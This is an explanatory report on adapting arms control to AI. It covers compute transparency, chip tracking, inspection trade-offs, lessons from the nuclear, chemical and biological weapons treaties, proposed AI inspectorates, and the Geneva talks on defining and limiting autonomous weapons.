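# Arms Control, Compute Transparency and Capability Limits for AI in International Security

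## Basic ideas of arms control, verification and computing power

Arms control is cooperation between potential enemies to limit the making, holding or use of military capabilities. Governments developed its methods mainly for warships and, after 1945, for nuclear weapons. The United States and China now compete over artificial intelligence (AI), and researchers, officials and AI companies have proposed adapting those methods to AI. Some proposals would limit what AI systems may do or how capable they may become. Others would let each side see how much computing power the other has. Verification, which means checking whether the parties to an agreement keep its rules, is a problem for nearly all of these proposals.

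### Cooperation between enemies

The most widely used definition of arms control comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who saw its essence as "cooperation even between potential enemies with respect to their military establishments". Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, explains that this was new because most Americans who thought about disarmament in the late 1950s saw it as separate from military policy, or opposed to it. Schelling and Halperin argued that the United States and the Soviet Union had common interests in military policy itself, where their conflict seemed sharpest. Both could lose a nuclear war, and each might even start one it did not want if it thought war was coming and that whoever struck first would gain a large advantage.

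Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin named three shared interests: avoiding a war that neither side wants, reducing the costs and risks of the arms competition, and containing the violence if war comes anyway (reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control*, 2009). None of these strictly requires fewer weapons. In *The Future of Arms Control*, Schelling allowed that the level of armament might not fall at all by some measures.

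Governments also negotiate arms control to seek an advantage over their rivals. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, treats this as a third purpose, alongside disarmament and stability. Between the world wars, for example, the United States and Britain imposed a ten-to-six ratio in naval strength on Japan, in their own favour. A country that proposes limits on AI may likewise want both to reduce a danger and to keep its lead.

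Measures differ in what they require of a rival. A limit on possession caps or bans a capability, such as a class of missile. A limit on use lets states keep a capability but prohibits certain uses of it, as the 1925 Geneva Protocol did for chemical and biological weapons in war. A transparency measure, such as advance notice of a missile test, does not restrict possession or use, but it makes surprise less likely. Under denial of supply, one state stops a rival from buying what it needs, without the rival's agreement. Export controls on AI chips are an example. They may slow a rival down as much as a treaty would, but the rival has no reason to help enforce them.

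### How developers make and run an AI model

Most current AI relies on neural networks, which are mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists data, algorithms and compute as the three technical ingredients of AI. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems.

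During training, computers feed the network examples, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and adjust the weights slightly to shrink the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Developers then refine the network with further training, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. The finished model is a file of weights. Running it to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference, and a company can run many copies at once.

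The size of an AI training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The total can be estimated by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and by the time they run. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would carry out about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at full speed. Half as many chips could do the same in 200 days, so a large run does not always need a very large machine.

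An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H200, is a processor built to do many of these calculations in parallel. Developers connect thousands of these chips in data centres, which need a lot of power and cooling. According to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, the largest site on record in November 2026 was the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, with a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

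The same chips can do different kinds of work. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, divides a laboratory's compute among serving customers, training stronger models and researching safety, and time spent on one of these is unavailable for the others. Counting a rival's chips therefore shows what the rival could do with them, but not what it is doing.

### Why outsiders can count chips

Data, algorithms and weights are information, so anyone who obtains a copy can make more at almost no cost, while the original owner still has everything. Satellite images cannot reveal a better training method. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues argue that this makes compute the easiest AI input to govern, because outsiders can detect large amounts of it, suppliers can withhold it, and its quantity is simple to measure and report.

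Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them, and the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. A government that wanted to track every new AI chip could start with these companies.

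Existing chips are harder to track. Epoch AI looks for data centres through news reports, building permits, company disclosures and commercial satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had located sites holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips and had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belonged to Chinese owners and the rest to smaller companies and unknown holders. Epoch was looking only for large, visible sites, so an intelligence agency should find more.

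Small sites are the hardest to find. Satellites can reliably detect facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss anything smaller. The cluster in the calculation above is about that size. Better algorithms may reduce the compute needed for dangerous capabilities. If that happens, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden facilities to be the first part of enforcement to fail. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that some specialised models might be dangerous at a scale too small for any compute rule to catch.

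### Why arms control is rare

A state can use its own satellites, sensors and spies, known together as national technical means, to check on a rival. The rival can also help by admitting inspectors or handing over records. Arming is expensive, and both sides would usually be better off if they agreed to arm less, so one might expect this kind of help to make agreements common.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections deter states from agreements because inspectors would see more than whether a state is complying. Someone who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base. They reject the usual explanation, that states fear secret cheating, because a state that means to comply could remove that fear by opening its territory. An agreement must therefore be transparent enough to expose cheating without revealing so much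 that the inspected state is no longer safe.

Their model has two states. A does the monitoring, and B might secretly build a new weapon. An attempt costs B an amount *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ. The deal saves both sides the cost of arming or fighting, and A can use that saving, *S*, to reward B for restraint. *G* is what B would gain from having the weapon, compared with what it would get if A caught and punished it. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, B will not cheat if

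[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*

The left side is the reward B can expect to lose, because A will always discover a finished weapon and will detect a failed attempt with probability τ. The right side is B's expected gain from trying. With the invented values λ = 0.2, *S* = 10, *G* = 35 and *k* = 1, the expected gain is 6, and B holds back only if A has at least a 50 percent chance of detecting a failed attempt.

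Suppose A's satellites and spies manage only 30 percent and A needs at least 50, so B has to let inspectors in. A also learns more about B's weaknesses from each extra visit. Past some point, A would gain more by attacking, or by using what it has learned to build up its own forces, than by keeping its promise. If that point comes at 60 percent, any level of access between 50 and 60 percent will work. If it comes at 45 percent, no deal is possible, even though both states would be richer with one.

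Without that danger, a deal is always possible in the model, however strongly B is tempted to cheat, because enough access would reveal cheating at once and A would be no worse off than if it had never signed.

One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The disputed sites included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of a security service that had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected him. The United States was backing attempts to overthrow the regime at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

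It is less certain how much of the historical record this trade-off explains. Coe and Vaynman argue that the Soviet Union began to accept inspections in the mid-1980s because procedures had become less intrusive and Moscow now judged that inspections would do little military harm. Jervis put more weight on the liberalisation of the Soviet system under Mikhail Gorbachev. Vaynman's later work also gives domestic politics a large role. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make agreements possible. The explanations overlap, since a government that is opening up has fewer secrets to protect. But if Jervis is right, good inspection design will not be enough to get Washington and Beijing to agree.

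### Silos, fermenters and data centres

The trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets is much worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves and scores each on two properties, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how it is developed, where it is deployed and how fast it could be converted from one use to the other. When it is low, inspectors have to look more closely. Integration is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy, and the higher it is, the more secrets a close inspection reveals.

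The military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time, as happened with long-range rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. The United States would not agree to a freeze on missiles without inspecting both, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles were in hardened silos, while larger space rockets still flew from well-known launch sites. American analysts could tell them apart from above, and the United States stopped asking for inspections. Long-range rockets also had few other uses, so an observer could learn little else from them.

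Biotechnology is the opposite case. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and strategy, points out that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. The plant around it may also be full of trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". They found five technologies in it and almost no agreements covering them. The exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, still has no standing verification system.

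They expected AI to end up there too, because the signs of military use would lie deep in a system's code and because soldiers and businesses would use AI for almost everything. But their data set left out components such as microprocessors, so they did not score data centres. The War on the Rocks article places large computing clusters "uneasily between" silos and biotechnology.

| Technology | Can an observer tell military from civilian use? | How widely do armed forces and civilians use it? |
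|---|---|---|
| Missile silos, from about 1970 | Yes, from above | Narrowly |
| Biotechnology, since 1953 | Rarely | Very widely, above all in civilian industry |
| AI data centres | The building is visible, but the purpose of the computing is not | Very widely, often in the same building |

In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, a data centre looks closer to the fermenter than the silo. It is easy to find, but a hall of chips training a military model looks much like one serving a chatbot. A rule can avoid part of this problem by ignoring purpose. If two states limit the size of every training run, civilian or military, an inspector does not need to know what the model is for, but does need to know how large each run was and whether anyone has hidden one. Integration remains a problem under any such rule, because an inspector who measures a cluster closely enough to find this out may also learn how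 fast the host can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national-security work.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies like AI, states may have more success restricting behaviour than limiting capabilities. Outsiders can often observe the effects of an action without entering anyone's facilities, but they learn of a violation only after it has done damage.

### Four questions for any agreement

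- **What does it limit?** The target may be chips, training runs, the abilities of a finished model or the ways people use it. A purely transparency-based arrangement limits none of these.
- **Who can check it?** A rival may be able to do so from outside, or only with the help of the host government, a company or an international body.
- **What does the check reveal?** Besides compliance, it may expose military weaknesses or commercial secrets.
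- **What follows a violation?** In Coe and Vaynman's model, detection deters B only because A then withdraws its reward. If nobody acts on an inspector's finding, the inspection deters nothing.

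## What nuclear, chemical and biological treaties offer as models

Proposals for international limits on AI borrow heavily from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on this history and concludes that the comparison can supply useful concepts and warnings even where nuclear institutions would not fit AI.

Some of the older treaties were much easier to check than others, especially when a weapon had a physical signature, such as radiation, or came in large objects that inspectors could count. It also helped if the weapon depended on a material that few places produce, and if the rivals were roughly equal, so that the same limit suited both. AI chips are countable and come from very few factories, but physical signatures and rough equality between rivals are harder to find in AI.

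### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s, scientists using distant seismometers could not always tell an underground nuclear explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted any ban on nuclear tests to let inspectors visit the site of a suspicious tremor.

The two sides haggled for years over the number of visits. According to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the United States suggested 20 a year in 1960 and the Soviet Union offered three. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer, saying that the West only wanted to send in spies. By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven, and the Soviet Union said it might accept two or three.

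Each number was a political judgment about how much doubt a government could accept. An article in War on the Rocks points out that no seismologist had produced either one. If 70 tremors a year were ambiguous, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would give them a 20 percent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would give them a 42 percent chance. Seismology can't determine which of those is enough. President Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the *Summary of Print Volume VII* from the State Department's Office of the Historian.

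In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up on a complete ban on nuclear tests. They signed a treaty that prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect with its own equipment, but allowed tests underground. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, judges that the treaty helped the superpowers keep developing weapons by making underground testing routine.

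Data centres pose a similar problem, since outsiders can see the buildings but not what the chips are computing. Negotiators could again limit only what they can see, such as very large training runs, but developers might then move their work into smaller ones. An inspector who arrives late is also worse off than in 1963, because a nuclear test leaves radioactive debris in the rock, while a cluster reused for other work may hold no trace of the earlier run unless someone kept the logs.

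### Telling two missiles apart

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The limit was zero, so a single banned missile anywhere would prove a violation. Verification was difficult because the Soviet Union could keep the SS-25, a longer-range missile whose first stage looked like that of the banned SS-20.

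American inspectors dealt with this partly at the factory gate. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe how thirty of them lived beside the missile plant at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans also X-rayed any container big enough to hold a banned missile, according to the essay *If you can't trust then verify*.

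At missile bases, inspectors used neutron detectors to distinguish the SS-20, which carried three warheads, from the SS-25, which carried one. Plutonium in a warhead emits neutrons that pass through the walls of a missile canister, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one. Inspectors placed a detector at agreed points around the closed canister and compared the readings with an agreed standard. They could identify the missile without opening the canister or learning how the warhead worked.

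Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts this with AI, where nothing in a model's weights or code gives an outward sign of whether the model will escalate a conflict or disobey an order. That is a serious objection to any treaty about how military models behave, but it matters less for one that limits only the amount of computing.

Monitoring at the factory gate has a closer equivalent in AI, because so few plants make advanced chips. But AI chips are small enough for a smuggler to carry in a suitcase, whereas an SS-20 missile was about 16 metres long. Inspectors at the gate could count new chips reliably and still lose track of them afterwards.

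The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty by 1991. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many as the United States, so the treaty did not depend on equal stocks. It ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a new missile that the treaty banned. Inspections had stopped in 2001, and American intelligence had detected the missile without them.

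### Counting warheads under START and New START

The two START agreements set limits above zero, which are harder to check than a ban because inspectors have to establish a total. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each country declared its forces in detail, and the other made a small number of surprise checks.

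Every six months, each side gave the other a database listing its missiles, launchers and bombers by base, with an identification number for each missile and bomber. Between these exchanges, each side notified the other of events such as a new missile leaving the factory. Satellites gave each side an independent view of the other's weapons, and both promised not to interfere with those satellites or hide weapons from them.

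Each side could also make 18 inspections a year. To check warheads, a team landed at an agreed airport and then named the base it wanted to see, and the host had to keep missiles from leaving that base. The host told the team how many warheads each missile there carried. The inspectors picked one missile, the host opened its front section with the warheads under covers, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. The host had a reason to declare every missile honestly, because it did not know which one the team would choose and one wrong count would have cast doubt on the whole database.

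This may be the most useful precedent for AI chips, which can carry serial numbers and be listed in a declaration. An inspector could pick a rack at random and compare it with the list. But chips, unlike missiles, have more than one purpose, and there are far more of them. New START covered 700 deployed missiles and bombers on each side, while the world has more than 20 million advanced AI chips.

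The lack of parity in AI is a bigger problem. Washington and Moscow had arsenals of similar size and could each destroy the other, so an equal ceiling restricted both about equally. An equal ceiling on compute would first restrict the side that has more. The War on the Rocks article adds that a lead in AI might turn into a lasting monopoly, in which case the leader would have no comparable reason to accept restraint.

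New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) calls it the last binding transparency framework for US and Russian strategic nuclear forces. Before the treaty expired, the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* warned that each country could add hundreds of warheads to its deployed missiles, and that without shared information both would plan for the worst case. The treaty's verification methods had worked for years, but they could not preserve it once relations between the two governments broke down.

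### The "IAEA for AI"

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is the institution people most often propose copying. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has suggested an equivalent for AI, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI among those who have cited the agency as a model.

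Its basic method is bookkeeping. A state declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors draw up a balance for each part of a facility:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50, ships 40 and ends with 207, then 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. Its inspectors check the figures by counting containers, weighing them and taking samples. Cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

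Small measurement errors become a problem at large plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. This is why the International Atomic Energy Agency relies on cameras and seals as well as material accounting.

Bookkeeping also fails if a state does not declare all of its material. Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre while Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme, partly in the same complex. In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors access to more places at short notice. They can swab surfaces for particles of uranium or plutonium, which may remain in a building for years, and compare the results with satellite images and trade records.

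An AI agency could keep similar accounts for computing. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors could ask the operator to account for all of them. But a secret data centre leaves no particles for inspectors to find. The accounts also could not reveal the theft of a model's weights, as nuclear accounts can reveal the theft of plutonium, because a thief who copies the weights leaves the originals in place.

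Writers on AI also tend to misunderstand whom the IAEA inspects. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) and his fellow nuclear specialist James McKeon distinguish two kinds of inspection that these writers often confuse. The IAEA checks that a state's civilian nuclear programme is really civilian, while treaties like New START let rival states check limits on each other's weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) leaves the United States, China and three other countries with nuclear arsenals that the IAEA does not inspect. Applying the same arrangement to AI would therefore restrict countries without the most advanced systems and do little about the rivalry between the two leading countries.

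That inequality may also make an agreement less stable. In *Who Watches the Watchers*, Meenakshi Neeharika Mangipudi coded 128 arms control agreements and found that inspection powers and the burden of compliance tended to rise together, while the right to contest a finding lagged behind. The essay cites India, which rejected the NPT as discriminatory, built a bomb and gained standing from it. Hatz's review describes an earlier failure of the same kind, the 1946 Baruch Plan, in which the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. One study in the review concludes that the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance.

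Panda and Christopher LaRoche argue in a 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, which Minval Politika carried in Russian, that the IAEA may also get too much credit for the small number of nuclear states. South Korea and Taiwan dropped their weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, and Argentina and Brazil did so after becoming democracies. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to build the bomb and succeeded. In a 2026 podcast, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda say that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing an international framework.

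Baker (2023) is more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. According to Hatz's summary, Baker argues that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking a nuclear one if states focus on chips and develop the methods early. That seems plausible for large declared clusters, but undeclared ones are harder to check, and an AI agency would lack the IAEA's best tool for doing so.

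### Chemical inspections that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and bans an entire class of weapon. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague watched members destroy their declared stockpiles until the work ended in 2023. They still visit declared chemical plants.

Chemical weapons leave physical evidence, because a laboratory can identify a nerve agent or its breakdown products in a sample. Their purpose is often clear too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that sarin, unlike a computing cluster, has no civilian use.

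The convention also allows challenge inspections, which are meant for hidden sites. Any member can demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can block a request it considers abusive, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority. During the inspection, the host may cover sensitive equipment and restrict access to some rooms, but must try to answer the suspicion in another way. AI negotiators could apply these rules to data centres with few changes.

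No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser may have to reveal how its spies learned of the site, and it will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The United States was embarrassed this way in 1993, before the convention took effect. It claimed that the Chinese freighter *Yinhe* was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China agreed to a search in Saudi Arabia, and the searchers found none.

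According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, states also do not invoke challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons. Other members pursued the matter through special investigations and the UN Security Council, and in 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint investigation that had blamed the Syrian government.

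### The biological convention and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it created no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes.

The Soviet Union was one of the countries responsible for the Biological Weapons Convention and violated it from the start. In the mid-1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other civilian products but hid much of a weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's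 institutes, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose trade secrets and work on biological defence. That objection describes the most severe form of the transparency trade-off, in which verification reveals too much and still detects too little. The War on the Rocks article also mentions a dispute over export controls, which some members wanted others to relax.

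AI and biology both have civilian and military uses, and in both a small sample can restore a whole stock. A vial of bacteria can grow into tonnes, and one copy of a model's weights can run on any suitable machines. The main difference is that fermenters are available almost everywhere, while advanced chips come from a handful of suppliers, an advantage for arms control that better algorithms could erode.

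Biopreparat also shows how a large programme can stay hidden behind a civilian purpose, even when thousands of employees know about it. Satellite images could show its buildings, but a defector had to explain what went on inside. If an AI agreement protected whistleblowers, its parties might learn things they would miss by counting chips.

### Which treaties check most closely

In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, brought together about 60 people for two days to apply its arms control data to AI. One team's paper, *Trust but Quantify* by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensively they provide for checking compliance. The score gives most weight to the number of checking mechanisms and the depth of access, followed by whether inspections start automatically and how much of a weapon's life cycle they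 cover. It gives less weight to the independence of the inspectors and the rules on satellites and other national technical means.

| Agreement | Score | Who checks whom |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 59 | The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, check each other |
| New START | 57 | The United States and Russia check each other |
| INF Treaty | 54 | The United States and the Soviet Union check each other |
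| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 49 | The IAEA checks Iran |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36 | Members fly over one another's territory |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 19 | No standing inspectorate |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17 | Members may inspect one another's stations at any time |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones, but the biological convention shows that danger alone does not explain the ranking. Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores to political symmetry, meaning that both sides had the same incentive and ability to demand checks. This explanation fits the three top-scoring treaties but not the Iran deal, in which one country accepted inspections in return for relief from sanctions. Unequal states can apparently agree on close checks if the stronger side offers something in return.

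The scores measure what a treaty provides for, which may differ from what happens in practice. New START would have kept its 57 points even in the years when no inspector visited a base. The team chose the weights itself and built a tool that lets users change them, so small differences in rank mean little.

For AI, Wan and colleagues expect that states could accept reporting duties and agreed triggers for inspection, but would resist deep access to systems and training data.

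### An inspection that starts by itself

Andersson Sundén and colleagues used the same database to study 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties, and proposed a new organisation for a treaty on AI. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases. Treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors in about 47 percent of cases, and those inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

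The proposed AI organisation would depend mainly on continuous monitoring of electricity grids, chip exports, cloud services and data that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and other sites when a member asked or the data looked strange. A sufficiently unusual pattern of computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government had to accuse another.

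An AI inspectorate modeled on the OPCW or IAEA would be hard to staff. Inspectors at those agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspection rules would also need frequent revision, because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

The automatic trigger removes some of the reasons governments stay silent about suspected violations. No government has to accuse another openly, and none is humiliated if the inspectors find nothing. No one has to reveal a spy either, as long as the evidence appears in the shared data. But if only one country's intelligence service knows about a hidden site, that country must still choose between exposing its source and keeping quiet.

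False alarms would become more common. If the network reviewed 500 sites every week and wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of them, it would trigger 130 needless inspections a year, compared with the 18 that New START allowed each side. Designers could make the trigger less sensitive, but it would then miss more real violations. The governments would have to agree on the setting in advance, and might well argue over it as they argued over three or seven visits.

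The test-ban monitoring network that inspired the design does not work automatically either. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not taken effect, provides for 337 monitoring facilities around the world, which send their data to governments. An on-site inspection would still need a request from a member and the votes of 30 of the 51 states on the executive council.

North Korea was a harder test. In 1992, IAEA samples indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The agency asked for a special inspection of two sites in 1993. North Korea refused, announced that it would leave the NPT, and tested a bomb in 2006. Because the agency had found the discrepancy and requested the inspection itself, it did not need a state willing to make the accusation, but it could not compel access.

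A patron could still protect a violator when states decide how to respond to a finding. In a treaty that included the United States and China, the suspect might itself have a veto in the Security Council. The trigger would help most against smaller states whose patrons do not care enough to block a punishment.

Routine inspection quotas may be a better way to avoid accusations between Washington and Beijing. Under New START, neither side needed a suspicion or an algorithm to justify using its 18 inspections a year, so an inspection did not imply an accusation. However, quotas cover only declared sites, and inspecting any others would still require some kind of trigger.

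### Preparing before an agreement is possible

Panda and McKeon argue that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has, and they expect the same for AI. They advise against planning around the worst case, because uncertainty about a rival's capabilities can lead governments into costly reactions. They also urge the AI field to assemble technical advisers and to work out definitions and procedures early, even if an agreement looks unlikely.

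Counting rules can change how much a treaty limit allows. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, so the official total could be lower than the real one. An AI treaty would need a similar rule on whether later refinement of a model counts as part of its training run. If refinement didn't count, developers could do much of their work outside the limit.

The essay ends by proposing an expert verification exchange. American and Soviet scientists did something similar in 1988, when each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. They were comparing methods for checking compliance with an unratified 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Steiger (2019) reports in *Joint Verification Experiment* that Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team, thought the main result was "the chance for interpersonal communications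 with the American nuclear physicists". The two governments agreed on detailed checking procedures in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December, sixteen years after they signed it.

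## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, finds and attacks targets by itself. Governments have discussed limits on such weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, in the longest-running attempt to restrict a military use of AI by treaty. In November 2026 the governments agreed to spend two more years developing an international instrument, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

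### A forum that decides by consensus

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. It restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, and has separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Supporters of binding rules want to add a protocol on autonomous weapons.

The parties decide by consensus, so one objection can stop any proposal, even if 127 parties want to negotiate. Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel all take part, partly because none of them can be outvoted.

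The parties took up the subject in 2013 and held informal expert meetings each year from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which any party can attend. The 2021 review conference failed to open negotiations, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible. The United States had suggested a voluntary code of conduct, but few others wanted one.

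In 2023 the parties asked the expert group to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This meant the group could draft the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired 30 days of formal meetings over three years, and the group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026.

### One drone under four definitions

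Suppose an army unit launches a drone that carries a camera and an explosive charge. The operator marks out an area of 100 square kilometres and sets the drone to search it for tanks for up to two hours. Onboard software analyses the camera images, and the drone dives at the first tank the software recognises, without human approval. In a second setting, the drone sends the operator a picture and waits for approval.

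The expert group's *Rolling text* (2025), its working draft, covered any weapon system that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The drone qualifies, even though a person told it to look for tanks. The final report kept this approach. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch stated for the record on 4 September that the group understood the definition to depend on what a system can do, whatever its purpose or main function. The drone counts as autonomous on that reading, even while it is waiting for approval.

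The report makes an exception for weapons that attack a specific group of targets chosen by people, such as a tank formation an operator has identified. A general category like "tanks" does not qualify. The exception matters for fire-and-forget missiles, which steer themselves towards a target a person has picked. In the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland calls the exception a loophole because an operator's judgment about a target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon flies.

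The Pentagon's 2023 directive uses similar wording, covering weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes weapons that select and engage targets based on sensor processing instead of human input.

China proposed a much narrower definition in 2018. A weapon would have to meet five conditions, including that nobody can stop it after launch and that it can learn and expand its abilities beyond what people expect.

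| Definition | Drone attacks without asking | Drone waits for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Expert group, 2026 | Autonomous | Autonomous, because it could attack without asking |
| Pentagon, 2023 | Autonomous | Arguably autonomous, for the same reason |
| Human Rights Watch | Autonomous | Probably not |
| China, 2018 | Not autonomous if the operator can recall it | Not autonomous |

These differences affect how much a government's support for a ban means. In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed China among the states calling for new law, but "on use only". Under China's 2018 definition, a ban on use would cover few weapons that any army would want, and it would let China keep developing them.

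### What the draft would ban and what it would regulate

Most states in the talks favour a two-tier approach, in which an agreement would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and regulate the rest.

The December 2025 draft would ban the use of autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, cannot tell civilians from combatants, or have effects that the user cannot anticipate and limit. Other autonomous weapons would need "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft suggested ways to provide it, including limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. Operators should also be able to deactivate the weapon, and its software should not be able to change the mission significantly without human involvement.

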